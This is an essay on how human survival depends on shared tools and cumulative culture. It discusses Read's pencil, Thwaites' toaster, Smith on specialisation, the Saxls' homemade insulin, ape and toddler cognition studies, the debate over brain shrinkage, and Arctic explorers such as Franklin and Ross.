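# How human survival depends on shared tools and knowledge, and what individuals lose by relying on them

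## Culture, know-how and the division of knowledge

People survive using tools, techniques and institutions that almost none of them could produce alone. Someone in a modern city eats food that strangers grew, drinks water that strangers cleaned and takes medicines she could not explain how to make. This dependence is far older than cities, since hunter-gatherers also rely on methods that none of them could have invented alone. Economists have mostly studied it as the division of labour, and anthropologists as the evolution of culture.

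### A pencil and a toaster

Leonard Read's *I, Pencil* (1958) traces the making of an ordinary yellow pencil, the Mongol 482, back to its raw materials. Loggers in northern California and Oregon fell the cedar. A mill at San Leandro cuts it into slats less than a quarter of an inch thick, dries them in a kiln and tints them. Miners in Ceylon dig the graphite, which other workers mix with Mississippi clay and bake for several hours at 1,850 degrees Fahrenheit. The metal band around the eraser is brass, which skilled workers make into sheets from zinc and copper. The eraser contains rubber only as a binder. Factice, which chemists make by reacting rapeseed oil with sulphur chloride, rubs out the pencil marks.

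The logger can fell a cedar but presumably knows nothing about factice, and the reverse is true of the chemist. Even the president of the pencil company contributes only a sliver of know-how. Read therefore claims that nobody on earth knows how to make a pencil. This is true in the sense that nobody has all the practised skills needed to turn ore, seeds and standing trees into that particular pencil, though a good engineer could probably sketch every stage on a sheet of paper, and anyone with a knife could wedge a lump of graphite into a split stick. Read also counts the people who grow the loggers' coffee and the men who poured concrete for the dam that powers the mill, and he stands by this when he imagines a reader protesting that it goes too far. Such a count has no obvious stopping place, which makes the dependence hard to quantify.

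Read, who had founded the free-market Foundation for Economic Education, argued that because no master mind directs the pencil's makers, governments should leave creative people alone. That does not follow. Read himself pointed out that nobody knows everything that goes into delivering the mail either, and the government delivered the mail. Knowledge is scattered whether the market or the government organizes the work, so we can't tell from that alone which is better.

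Half a century later Thomas Thwaites, a London design student, tried to make a toaster without the chain of specialists. *The Toaster Project* (Thwaites, 2011) describes how he bought the cheapest electric toaster he could find, for £3.94, and took it apart. He found 157 parts, or 404 counting the copper strands in the power cord and the foils in the capacitors. He estimated that it contained at least 38 materials, 18 of them plastics, and thought a chemist might find more than a hundred. He cut the list to five (steel, mica, plastic, copper and nickel) and set out to get each of them from the ground. The job took nine months and cost £1,187.54.

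In a talk about the project, *How I built a toaster*, Thwaites recalls that modern metallurgy textbooks did not help him smelt iron because they were written for readers with a smelting plant. He instead copied a furnace from a woodcut in a sixteenth-century treatise, using a leaf blower in place of the bellows. After a day and half a night, he had a lump that was not iron. He then found a patent for industrial microwave furnaces and finished the smelting in a microwave. He had less success with plastic. BP refused to fly him to an oil rig to collect a jug of crude, and snails ate the substitute he made from potato starch, so he used scrap from a recycling firm in Manchester. The finished toaster worked for about five seconds before its heating element melted, though he told Marketplace (2011) that the bread got warm.

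The project was one amateur's attempt to meet a degree show deadline, so it doesn't establish the limit of what a determined person could do. On the project's website, quoted by Marketplace (2009), he guessed that a few more attempts with the old furnace would have succeeded. But he also had help throughout. On his *Toaster Project* page, Thwaites (2010) cheerfully admits to cheating, and counts the trains he took, Wikipedia and the shoes he wore to walk to the mines. This help made success more likely, so it is telling that he still managed only five seconds of toast. He failed with the furnace because he lacked skill, and with the crude oil because he lacked access to it. He was also short of time, and told a reader of the page that he doubted one lifetime would be enough even for somebody with perfect knowledge. People therefore rely on others for materials and labour as well as knowledge.

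### What the terms mean

Know-how is the practised ability to do something, as distinct from knowing facts about it. Thwaites got the facts about iron within a few days from a professor at the Royal School of Mines and a library, but he lacked the practised judgement of heat, charcoal and timing that a medieval smelter would have had. In *A toast to reverse engineering*, an interview with the trade magazine Machine Design, he said he had expected smelting to be easy because "we" have done it for thousands of years, though he had never done it himself.

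Culture is information that affects behaviour and that people acquire from others by teaching, imitation or other social learning. This definition closely follows one that *Trust and Cooperation* takes from Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, two leading theorists of cultural evolution. It is broader than the everyday sense of the word, and covers a bread recipe or a way of knotting a net as much as a religion. Social learning, on the standard definition in *A deepening understanding of animal culture suggests lessons for conservation*, is any learning made easier by observing or interacting with another animal or its products. Because products count, copying a furnace from an old woodcut is social learning, even though the woodcut's maker is long dead. Social learning contrasts with working something out alone by trial and error.

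Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique built up over generations until no individual could have invented it alone. Some researchers use a looser definition. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, require four steps: somebody changes a behaviour, others learn the change socially, the change improves performance, and the steps repeat, producing further improvements. A technique could meet those conditions even if a clever individual might have invented it unaided. The stricter test, which *Cumulative culture in nonhumans* traces through earlier reviews, adds that no individual could have invented the result alone. One such review, mostly of primates, found no nonhuman species that passed. The stricter definition is the useful one for judging how far people depend on each other, because a person who could have invented a technique alone does not strictly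 need anybody to hand it down.

Even paper clips and dinner forks came out of a succession of worse designs, as Richerson and Boyd (2020) note in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*. They argue more generally that many people applying modest intelligence to inventing and selecting practices over many generations produce better adaptations than any genius could.

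But a single person may still be able to learn a technique that no one could have invented alone. A smith can learn to forge a fork in far less time than it took people to develop forks. Being unable to invent the techniques one depends on is therefore different from being unable to master them even with good teachers.

### The forager and the city dweller

An adult in a hunter-gatherer band can do most of the things the band depends on to live. Adam Smith, in *Education of Workers*, a passage from Book V of the *Wealth of Nations* (1776), wrote that in societies of hunters and shepherds every man can do almost everything that any other man does. Smith relied on books and conjecture, and later anthropology qualifies his claim. Men and women learn different skills, and Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, list a social as well as a sexual division of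 labour among the features of forager life. The skills also take a long time to learn. Richerson and Boyd report that Ache hunters in South America get their best returns at a later age than they reach their peak strength, apparently because the skill takes so long to acquire, and that a study of hunters in 40 societies found a similar pattern, with a good deal of variation. Some of the knowledge can't be learned by watching alone. *Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge*, a study of Koygu hunter-gatherers and Nyangatom pastoralists in southern Ethiopia, examines how children learn such things, and earlier fieldwork among hunter-gatherers suggests that they teach subtly, with little open instruction.

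Foragers depend on one another. Bands share the meat of large animals, relatives feed the children of nursing mothers, and healthy adults look after the sick and injured. A forager alone is in serious danger. Still, a middle-aged man and woman probably know between them most of the techniques their band needs, and they can replace a broken bow or a burned shelter. An outsider without those techniques is much worse off in the same place, as stranded explorers repeatedly discovered.

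City dwellers depend on shared tools, meaning the artefacts, infrastructure, medicines and institutions that a person uses but could not make or run alone. Experts are almost as dependent as their customers. An engineer who runs a water-treatment works does not know how to cast its pumps or manufacture its chlorine, and the people who do know rely on an electricity supply they do not understand. Adam Smith described this kind of dependence before electricity grids existed. In the first chapter of the *Wealth of Nations*, *Of the Division of Labor*, he lists the workers needed to make a day-labourer's coarse woollen coat, including the shepherd, wool-comber, dyer, spinner and weaver, and the sailors who fetched the dyes. Making the shears alone requires a miner, a charcoal burner, a brickmaker, a furnace builder and a smith. He concluded that the poorest person in a civilised country could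 not have even this plain standard of living without the help of many thousands of people.

A forager and the people she camps with have most of the knowledge and skills she depends on, while a city dweller has only a small part of a far larger stock and has never met most of the people who have the rest.

### Smith on specialisation

To explain how that larger stock arises, Smith begins with a small pin factory he visited. The work was divided into about eighteen operations, with one man drawing out the wire, another straightening it, a third cutting it and a fourth pointing it. Ten men with poor equipment made more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Smith thought an untrained man working alone could hardly make one pin a day, and certainly not twenty. By his estimate, the gain per man was between 240-fold and 4,800-fold.

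The comparison exaggerates the gains from the division of labour, because it sets practised men with some machinery against a novice with none. A fairer comparison would use a craftsman who had spent his life making whole pins. Smith's figures for nails are closer to that. He had heard that a common smith who had never made nails would turn out two or three hundred bad ones in a day. A smith who made them as a sideline could seldom make more than 800 or 1,000, while boys who had never done any other work made more than 2,300. All of them forged the entire nail, so the difference is mostly know-how. The boys made between two and three times as many nails as the part-timer, and roughly eight to eleven times as many as the smith who was new to it. These gains are large, but far smaller than a factor of 4,800.

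Smith gave three reasons for the increase. Repetition makes a worker more dexterous, staying at one task saves the time lost in switching, and concentrating on a single operation leads people to invent machines for it. Specialisation also widens the range of things a group can do. Suppose that ten people can each master twenty techniques. If all ten learn the same twenty, the group has twenty techniques, and any survivor could carry on all of them. If each learns a different twenty, the group has two hundred, but each member can perform only a tenth of the techniques she depends on. If she dies without having trained a successor, the group loses her twenty techniques.

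Population size limits how far people can specialise. Smith argued that the division of labour can extend only as far as the market does, and *Compounding Interest* (2026), Liberty Fund's set of essays for the 250th anniversary of *The Wealth of Nations*, quotes his remark that some trades can exist only in a great town. He also thought farm work was hard to divide, because ploughing, sowing and reaping fall in different seasons and one man may as well do all of them.

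Smith worried about the effect of the division of labour on workers. In *Education of Workers* he argues that most people's everyday work forms their understanding. A man who spends his life on a few simple operations never has to think his way out of a difficulty, so he loses the habit of thinking and becomes "as stupid and ignorant" as a human being can be. Smith expected this to happen to most people in every improved society unless the government took pains to prevent it. He proposed cheap parish schools that would teach reading, writing and accounts, with elementary geometry and mechanics instead of a little Latin.

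The remedy makes sense only if circumstances cause the damage, as Smith believed they did. In the chapter *Of the Principle which gives Occasion to the Division of Labour*, he says that a philosopher and a street porter were probably much alike until the age of six or eight, and that habit, custom and education then caused most of the difference between them.

Smith's warning makes two claims. The first, that a pin-maker cannot weave or farm, is close to true by definition. The second, that pin-making wears down his ability to reason (to draw inferences, find causes and solve unfamiliar problems), is a psychological claim for which Smith offered no evidence beyond his own impression of labouring people. His first chapter contains something like a counterexample. A boy employed only to open and shut a valve on an early steam engine noticed that a string tied to another part of the machine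 would do it for him, and went off to play. The Liberty Fund essay on Book I considers both passages and says that narrowing a worker's attention is generally bad for him but leads some workers to find better methods. It also notes that Smith credits the division of labour with raising each workman's dexterity, but not his skill or judgement. Perhaps the effect depends on whether the worker still has problems to solve, as the boy did when he wanted to leave the valve and play.

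Economists and psychologists now use the word deskilling for losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a tool or another person does the work. Smith left open whether this loss stops at particular skills or extends to the ability to reason, and the answer bears on what a city dweller lacks when she cannot purify water or set a bone. Specialization also means that a whole population may lose a technique when too few people know it, and this need not happen the way one person gets rusty. Some thinking may not belong to any one person when it is spread across people and instruments. Death records can partly show how much harm this dependence does when electricity, clean water or medicine stops. It is also an open question whether anyone can say what share of human survival depends on shared tools, since Read could find no place to stop counting what goes into a pencil.

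## Not knowing how, and not being able to work it out

A person who fails at a task may lack the facts, the practice, the materials and helpers, or the reasoning capacity it requires. Suppose four people cannot bake a loaf of bread. One has never heard of yeast, another has read about kneading but never tried it, and a third has no flour. The fourth has dementia and loses track of the recipe halfway through. An observer who knew only that they had failed could not tell what each person lacked.

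One way to find the cause of a failure is to supply one of the missing things and see whether the person then succeeds. If a baker can make bread once she has flour, flour was all she lacked. Continued failure is harder to interpret. A baker with neither flour nor yeast will still fail after a neighbour brings flour, and the neighbour may wrongly conclude that she isn't very bright. Reasoning ability can't be supplied in this way, so an observer can infer that it is missing only if the person still fails after being given the necessary facts, practice and materials. People seldom test this thoroughly before they judge somebody's intelligence.

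Practical skill takes longer to acquire than facts. Thwaites learned about smelting within days but still could not judge how well his furnace was working. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, gave the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen the facts and practice he needed to live in the Arctic, but presumably did not change his ability to reason.

People can also partly make up for a shortage of one thing with more of another. A detailed recipe leaves a cook little to work out, while a cook who understands dough can fill the gaps in a bad recipe. A helper may contribute facts and practiced skill as well as labor. The test therefore shows whether a person has enough reasoning capacity for a task with a given amount of help, not how much she has in total.

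### Insulin in Shanghai

Eva and Victor Saxl, a young Jewish couple from Czechoslovakia, faced something close to this test. They married in 1940 and fled to Shanghai, where Victor, a textile engineer, managed a woollen mill and Eva taught languages. Neither had medical training. Within a year doctors diagnosed Eva with type 1 diabetes, which kills people who cannot get insulin. After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Japanese occupiers cut off the city's medical supplies.

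*They made their own insulin*, by the retired diabetes nurse Ellen Davis, gives the fullest account of what they did next. Doctors lent the couple medical textbooks in six languages, all of which they could read. They decided to follow the method of Frederick Banting and Charles Best, the Canadian scientists who had first extracted insulin from animal pancreases about twenty years earlier. They knitted stockings to raise money, and Eva went to a slaughterhouse at five each morning to buy water buffalo pancreases, carrying them away in thermos flasks. A Chinese food chemist helped them experiment in a small basement laboratory. They crushed the organs in a meat grinder that had belonged to Eva's mother, and refined the result with alcohol, ice and a centrifuge.

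The product was brown and murky, and they could not measure its strength. They tested it on rabbits. When Eva had five days of manufactured insulin left, she took the first human dose, and it worked. Two hospital patients close to death also recovered on it. The Saxls then set up a clinic, rationed each patient to sixteen units a day, and by Davis's account kept about 420 people alive until the war ended.

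Accounts differ on the details. Davis says the work took months, while Miller, in *Victor and Eva Saxl*, a radio essay for the University of Houston, says Victor had only weeks. Miller also puts the number of patients at over 400, but an anonymous blogger, in *History of the Preparation of Insulin* (2013), takes a figure of 200 from a popular book on diabetes. That book also names a textbook, "Beckman's Internal Medicine", but the blogger could find no record of it and suspects Eva meant a 1925 volume on insulin from the Munich publisher Bergmann. Much of the story seems to rest on what the Saxls told people afterwards, so it is better evidence that they made usable insulin than of exactly how many people it saved.

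The Saxls began without the facts, the materials or any practice in biochemistry. They got the facts from borrowed textbooks. A printed method can spare its reader a great deal of thought. The one the blogger reproduces, from a later textbook and based on a 1931 procedure, gives the quantities, temperatures and order of steps, and explains how to check the product by injecting a fasting rabbit and watching for signs of low blood sugar. Most of the materials came from the slaughterhouse and the chemist, and Chinese and Japanese neighbours took risks to bring ice and alcohol. The couple gained practice by making batches. From the start, though, they could follow a difficult account in a foreign language, adapt it to a different animal and devise safe enough trials.

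We can't tell how much each kind of help contributed, because the Saxls received all of it at about the same time. The main difficulty is that accounts of the food chemist's role differ. Miller mentions him only as providing laboratory space, but in Davis's version he took part in the experiments, and he may have brought practical skill that the textbooks could not provide. Practice mattered even to the people who invented the process. *Health Observance*, a history from the American society for biochemists (ASBMB), describes how James Collip purified insulin in Toronto by mashing pig pancreas into alcohol and water and slowly raising the proportion of alcohol, but failed when he followed his own recipe to make larger batches.

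The doctors who lent the books had the facts and more relevant practice than a textile engineer. They refused to take part because they feared producing a lethal batch, not because they were unable to do it. Eva had a better reason to take the risk, since she would die without insulin. We are also more likely to hear about attempts that succeeded, because anyone who died trying could not describe it afterward. The case shows that two educated people without medical training could reproduce a recent scientific achievement once they had a written method and some help. They did not have to discover that the pancreas makes insulin, or that alcohol separates it from the rest of the tissue.

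### Toddlers and apes

The Saxls had years of schooling before their time in the basement, so we can't tell from their success how much of their reasoning ability they owed to other people. One way to approach that question is to compare children who have not yet started school with other apes. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same set of tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo and averaged ten years old; the orangutans lived at a care centre in Indonesia and averaged six.

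The battery had sixteen tasks and took each participant three to five hours, spread over several days. The physical tasks included finding a hidden reward after its container moved, choosing the larger of two quantities, and working out from a noise which cup held food. The social tasks covered learning from a demonstration, communicating by gesture, and theory of mind, the ability to infer what someone else sees or intends. Herrmann and colleagues wanted to distinguish between two explanations of human cleverness. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better on all the tasks. If humans have a special talent for learning from others and acquire most of their other abilities through it, small children should have been ahead mainly on the social tasks.

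| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Theory of mind | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children tied with the chimpanzees on the physical tasks and scored about twice as high as either ape species on the social ones. But both results depend heavily on a few trials. Social learning, which had three trials, accounts for about two-thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees. Without it, the children would still lead by roughly 69% to 49%. The tie on causality depends on a single trial, raking in a reward with a stick, in which chimpanzees succeeded 74% of the time and children 23%. On the other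 three causality tasks, the children averaged about 80% and the chimpanzees 63%.

Herrmann and colleagues noticed this pattern and conceded that the distinctive human ability might be a grasp of hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. If so, even toddlers have a modest advantage over apes in reasoning, because finding causes is a large part of reasoning.

Other primatologists thought the tests were unfair to the apes. De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008), in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes*, pointed out that humans tested both groups, so only the children faced a member of their own species. The children also sat with a parent and heard spoken instructions, while the apes sat alone behind a barrier. De Waal and colleagues thought these differences would hurt the apes most on social tasks, and noted that chimpanzees learn well from familiar chimpanzees. Herrmann's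 team replied that the parent, the barrier and the instructions would have affected the physical tasks just as much, so they could not explain why the apes fell behind only on the social ones. The team had also measured how readily each participant approached strangers and new objects. The children were shyer than the apes, and boldness did not predict social scores in any species.

In the same reply, Herrmann's team said that apes are skilled social learners who often prefer to solve a problem in their own way. The Los Angeles Times article *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps* describes a task in which an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The toddlers copied her, but the apes tried to bite the tube open. The chimpanzees' 10% score for social learning may therefore partly reflect a lack of interest in copying, as well as a limited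 ability to learn by watching.

A broader objection is that the apes and children were raised differently. Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2019), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, compare the ape studies with old intelligence tests that ranked human groups without allowing for their unequal preparation. They argue that apes raised in institutions can be expected to do worse than children raised in Western families, above all on tests that use Western habits such as pointing. Tomasello and Call (2008) had replied to an earlier version of this criticism that no evidence showed captive apes to have fewer skills than wild ones, and that some evidence, especially from apes raised by humans, suggested they have more. This helps defend the use of captive apes, but it also supports the view that upbringing matters. If apes perform better after living with people, the children's two and a half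 years of living with people probably improved their performance too.

The comparison is also a limited guide to adults. People eventually far outperform chimpanzees on physical problems, which could be because they learn from others, as Herrmann and colleagues believe, or because their brains grow a lot after age two. Testing children at only one age cannot separate these explanations.

### Learned ways of thinking

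The flour test depends on separating a person's capacity to reason from what others have taught her. But if people learn from others how to reason, a lack of reasoning capacity may itself be a lack of culture. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, accepts much of this. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, argue that culture supplies thinking tools such as counting systems and fractions. They argue that it also shapes what people accept as evidence, including whether a dream is a reason to believe something.

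Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, suspects that people learn even the abilities they use to learn from others. Clarke and Heyes (2016) make this case in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, a review of Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Henrich credits culture with producing complex tools, practices and beliefs that no individual was clever enough to design, but he treats imitating, reading other minds and choosing whom to copy as genetic adaptations. Clarke and Heyes ask why cultural evolution could not have produced these abilities too. They call abilities learned this way cognitive gadgets, in contrast to cognitive instincts. In their view, children inherit a tolerant temperament, a tendency to pay attention to other people, and unusually powerful general mechanisms for learning, memory and self-control. Children then develop imitation and the other abilities through years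 of contact with people who already have them.

Their best evidence concerns imitation. Earlier studies had reported that newborns copy facial gestures, which would be hard to explain by learning. A later study tested more than a hundred infants on eleven gestures at one, three, six and nine weeks old and found no sign of imitation at any of these ages. A study of two-year-old twins attributed 42% of the variation in imitative ability to the environment that twins share, 28% to each twin's separate experience, and only 30% to genes.

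The infant study removes an argument that imitation is an instinct, but it does not establish that imitation is learned, because many inherited traits, such as teeth, appear late. The twin figures are also weaker evidence than they seem, since they concern why some toddlers imitate better than others, not why toddlers imitate at all. The two can have different causes. Nearly everyone has two legs because of their genes, for example, but most differences in leg number come from accidents and surgery.

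Clarke and Heyes also consider how Henrich might respond. He could say that useful learned abilities eventually become genetic. They answer that culture sometimes does a job so well that no genetic change is needed. Cheese and yoghurt, for example, slowed the evolution of lactose tolerance because they provide much of the nourishment of milk with little of its lactose. Henrich could also point out that these abilities appear before the age of five and are weaker in chimpanzees. Clarke and Heyes reply that children have already spent five years among people by that age, and that they may outdo chimpanzees because they have stronger general learning mechanisms and a richer culture around them.

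This last reply is a rival explanation of the toddler results, but the tie on physical tasks counts somewhat against it, because stronger general learning should help with hidden rewards and quantities as well as with gestures. Heyes could answer that the tests measured what participants could already do, not how fast they learned, and that adults spend more time teaching small children to communicate than to track a reward under a moving cup. Both accounts fit the data. Clarke and Heyes grant that instincts for culture are perfectly plausible, and claim only that the evidence from cognitive science does not support them.

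The Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria tested logic more directly than studies of imitation and mind-reading do. In the early 1930s, he interviewed villagers in Central Asia, whom Soviet schools were only beginning to reach. He told them that all bears in the snowy far north are white and that a certain place is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many villagers without schooling declined to answer because they had never been to the place. People with even a little schooling usually answered that the bears are white. Luria thought that social change and education had changed how they reasoned.

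But a man who refuses to describe bears he has never seen is reasoning too, from the sensible rule that people should vouch only for what they know. He may be unfamiliar with the odd kind of question that requires him to accept a stranger's premises and ignore everything else. An interviewer could check by explaining this convention and asking him to treat the premises as part of a story. If he then answers correctly, he was already able to draw the inference.

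Measurements of schooling and IQ raise a similar problem. Children who score well tend to stay in school longer, so a simple correlation between schooling and scores proves little. Better studies take children who got more schooling only because of a birthday cutoff or a change in the school-leaving age, and compare them with children who got less. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined such studies in 2018 and found that extra schooling raises IQ scores. Part of the gain could come from vocabulary and general knowledge, and part from practice at sitting still and answering abstract questions. Some of it may be better reasoning, which Adam Smith hoped parish schools would preserve in pin-makers, but a higher total score doesn't show how much.

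Not knowing how to do something is still different from being unable to work it out, but the ability to work things out seems to be partly learned. It seems to combine general abilities to learn, remember and concentrate with methods that people pick up from others, such as arithmetic or arguing from a premise one doubts. Teaching someone can still show which of these they lack, if it goes on for long enough. Somebody who cannot solve a problem after an hour's explanation but can after two years of school lacked a method. These methods are products of culture, as water-treatment works are, but a city dweller who has learned long division can still do it when the power fails.

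### Whether human brains shrank

If groups have taken over much of the thinking that individuals once did, natural selection might have reduced individuals' general abilities as well. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) proposed something like this. They collected 985 measurements of skull capacity from fossil apes, human ancestors and modern people over the last ten million years, and looked for dates at which the trend changed. In their main analysis, which left out two small-brained species of early human, brain growth sped up about 2.1 million years ago and slowed about 1.5 million years ago. Brains began to shrink only 3,000 years ago. At the estimated rate, they would have lost roughly 11% of their size since then.

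They suggested that people had begun to store knowledge outside their heads and make decisions in groups, so individuals could manage with smaller brains, which use less energy. They compared people to ants, whose colonies also divide labour and decide collectively. The recent date mattered to the argument because it seemed to rule out other explanations. Bodies had begun to shrink tens of thousands of years earlier, and farming and the taming of human aggression also seemed too early.

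Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction…?*, reanalysed the same skulls and found no such change. More than half of the skulls, 578, were in a single category dated to 100 years ago, while only 23 came from the critical period between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. The recent skulls were also poorly suited to testing the theory. They included 165 from Australian hunter-gatherers, who had not gone through the transition to farming and cities that supposedly caused the shrinkage, and 307 from a museum collection with too little information to say what kind of society the people had lived in. The average volume for the category was 1,297 cubic centimetres, well below published estimates for living people, which run from about 1,340 to 1,460.

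To stop the recent skulls from dominating the result, Villmoare and Grabowski limited the data to modern humans and replaced the skulls from each century with their average. They found no significant change 3,000 years ago, whether they looked at the last 300,000 years or the last 30,000. They also ran a significance test that DeSilva's team had not reported, and no change near that date passed it even in the original data. They concluded that human brain size has been remarkably stable for 300,000 years. That conclusion is too strong, because averaging turned the 578 recent skulls into a single data point, and with so few points left, a real decline of several per cent could easily go undetected.

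DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, maintained that the decrease is real and that the open questions are when and why it happened. Other specialists agree that brains have shrunk, but over a longer period. Stringer, in *Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?*, dates the decline to the last 10,000 to 20,000 years and thinks that smaller bodies very likely explain some of it. So brains may well have shrunk somewhat, but the date of 3,000 years ago looks unreliable, and the argument that shared knowledge caused the shrinkage depended on that date.

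The theory would have problems even if the decline in brain size were dated better. Henrich and Muthukrishna argue that reliance on shared knowledge made human brains larger over two million years, because people with bigger brains could learn more from others. DeSilva's team argues that reliance on shared knowledge later made brains smaller. Both could be true at different times, but an explanation that fits growth and shrinkage equally well needs independent evidence of when the effect reversed, and research on ants cannot provide it. Skull capacity is also a crude measure of reasoning, and we cannot test the reasoning of people who died 5,000 years ago, so even a well-dated decline would not show that people had become worse at working things out.

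## What stranded explorers show about intelligence and culture

Modern humans left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago and had reached the Arctic Ocean by about 30,000 years ago. Their genes changed only a little along the way, so they must have survived the cold mainly with technology such as tailored clothes, shelters and lamps. Psychologists and anthropologists disagree about how people acquired that technology. Some of the best-known evidence comes from explorers who starved in places where other people lived well.

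In *The Cognitive Niche*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2010) gives reasoning much of the credit for human survival. He points out that nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, and that organisms evolve defences such as speed, armour and poison. Other animals overcome these defences by evolving too, which takes many generations. A person can think of a trap, or a way to soak the poison out of a root, within a lifetime, and plants and animals cannot evolve new defences nearly as fast. Pinker, following the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore, calls this way of life the cognitive niche, a niche being an organism's role in its ecosystem.

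Pinker gives an example from the Yanomamö of the Amazon. Some hunters had smoked an armadillo in its burrow and dug several holes without finding it. One of them tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it, while the others put their ears to the ground and listened for the knot. They dug where they heard it and found the armadillo at the first attempt. Pinker says the hunters had inherited some of this ingenuity from earlier generations and improvised the rest. He also counts language, cooperation and learning from others as parts of the cognitive niche.

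Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich think this account still gives individuals too much credit. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, accept that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this explains why people live almost everywhere. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Even the simplest foraging life depends on a large stock of local knowledge, tools and social arrangements.
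2. No individual is clever enough to work out that stock alone in a lifetime.
3. People acquire it by learning from others, and a population can improve it over generations even if nobody fully understands it.
4. Other species differ greatly in intelligence, yet none has spread as widely as humans. Humans are also far better than any other species at learning from one another.
5. So people owe their range mainly to social learning, and intelligence alone cannot explain it.

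Henrich told CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, that intelligence alone "isn't the whole story, or the most important part of the story". The second claim, that something else matters more, is much harder to show than the first.

### A winter on King William Island

Boyd and colleagues ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on a beach on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where the winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Netsilik have lived there for almost a thousand years. They made parkas from the skins of caribou killed in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and softened the skins by scraping, moistening and stretching them. They wore five layers on their feet. Women made the boots waterproof with a complicated double stitch, using caribou sinew as thread and bone needles so fine that the holes were narrower than the thread.

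They built domed shelters about three metres high from snow blocks, with a long entrance tunnel and a lining of skins. The inside could reach 10 to 20 °C while the walls stayed close to freezing. No trees grow on the island, so they burned seal fat in soapstone lamps with moss wicks, and used the heat to cook and melt ice for drinking water.

To get the fat, people had to catch seals, which keep several breathing holes open in the winter ice. Teams of hunters watched as many holes as they could, in places where snow muffled their footsteps. A hunter would open the icy crust, sniff to check that a seal was still using the hole, and feel out its shape with a curved antler probe. He then covered most of the opening with snow, hung a bit of down over the rest and stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours. When the down moved, he drove in his harpoon with all his weight and held on to the line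 until the seal tired. In the warmer months the same people speared fish and shot caribou with short bows made from driftwood, horn and antler and strengthened with a web of sinew.

A castaway would not need everything on this list. He needs some way to kill a seal, but it doesn't have to be the Inuit way. British sailors had guns, and ships full of iron and timber that they could make into harpoons. They could also have eaten the meat raw. Boyd and colleagues do not test whether such a shortcut would work. They ask whether the reader could learn enough to survive alone, and answer that they don't think so.

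The shortcut replaces the tools more easily than the knowledge. A hunter could feel out a breathing hole with an iron rod as well as with an antler, but he has to know that the holes exist, how to find one under the snow and why he must keep still. A gun is not much use against a seal under the ice. Even someone who eats seal raw has to burn fat to melt snow for water. Premise 1 therefore holds in a weaker form. A person needs some workable set of methods, such as the Netsilik one, and any such set probably includes much that a newcomer doesn't know.

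### Franklin, Ross and Amundsen

*Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died* (Bayne, 2020) reconstructs Sir John Franklin's expedition to find the Northwest Passage, which left England in May 1845 with two ships and food for three years. Three sailors died in the first winter. In September 1846 the ships became trapped in ice north-west of King William Island, and they were still trapped the following summer. Franklin died in June 1847. By April 1848, 24 of the 129 men were dead, and the other 105 set off on foot for a river more than 200 miles away, dragging heavy sledges.

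None of them got home. In 1854 Inuit told the explorer John Rae that seal hunters had met about forty white men hauling a boat south. According to Carleton College's *Searches & Final Moments*, the men explained by signs that they were looking for food, and bought some seal meat. Inuit later found about 35 bodies, some with signs of cannibalism.

Boyd and colleagues say that the sailors had two years to use their intelligence and still failed to learn how to live there. This exaggerates the sailors' opportunity to learn, because they spent most of that time on board, eating the navy's food. They had little reason to hunt seals until the stores ran low, and by then many were probably ill. *Big Franklin Book makes waves in Alaska* (2025), a review of a book by Ken McGoogan, notes that 34% of the officers but only 14% of the crew had died before the men abandoned the ships. Those who died before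 then cannot simply have starved because they lacked hunting skills, since the ships still had food.

But illness is not entirely a separate explanation. Bayne thinks scurvy was certainly widespread by the time the crew left the ships, and fresh meat prevents scurvy. Captain John Ross had understood this more than a decade earlier, when he and his nephew James led a crew of 23, including themselves, through four winters nearby, from 1829 to 1833. Three men died, two of them from diseases they had brought from England. About a hundred Inuit settled near the ship in the first winter, and James spoke their language fluently. The crew bought fur clothing, drove dog sledges, learned to trap animals and, in the summer of 1831, obtained 2,800 salmon. The Inuit then moved out of reach, and Ross's men survived two more winters using what they had learned and supplies from an earlier shipwreck.

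Ross's crew also show how much a partial education can help. James's Inuit guides could build a snow house in under 45 minutes, but the British never mastered it. They survived by piling snow over a frame of spars and canvas instead. In their last winter, James shot two bears and a seal, and most of their meat came from foxes trapped by Inuit methods. They found their own way to eat and keep warm, as a castaway could according to the objection about seals, but they got many of the ideas from the Inuit.

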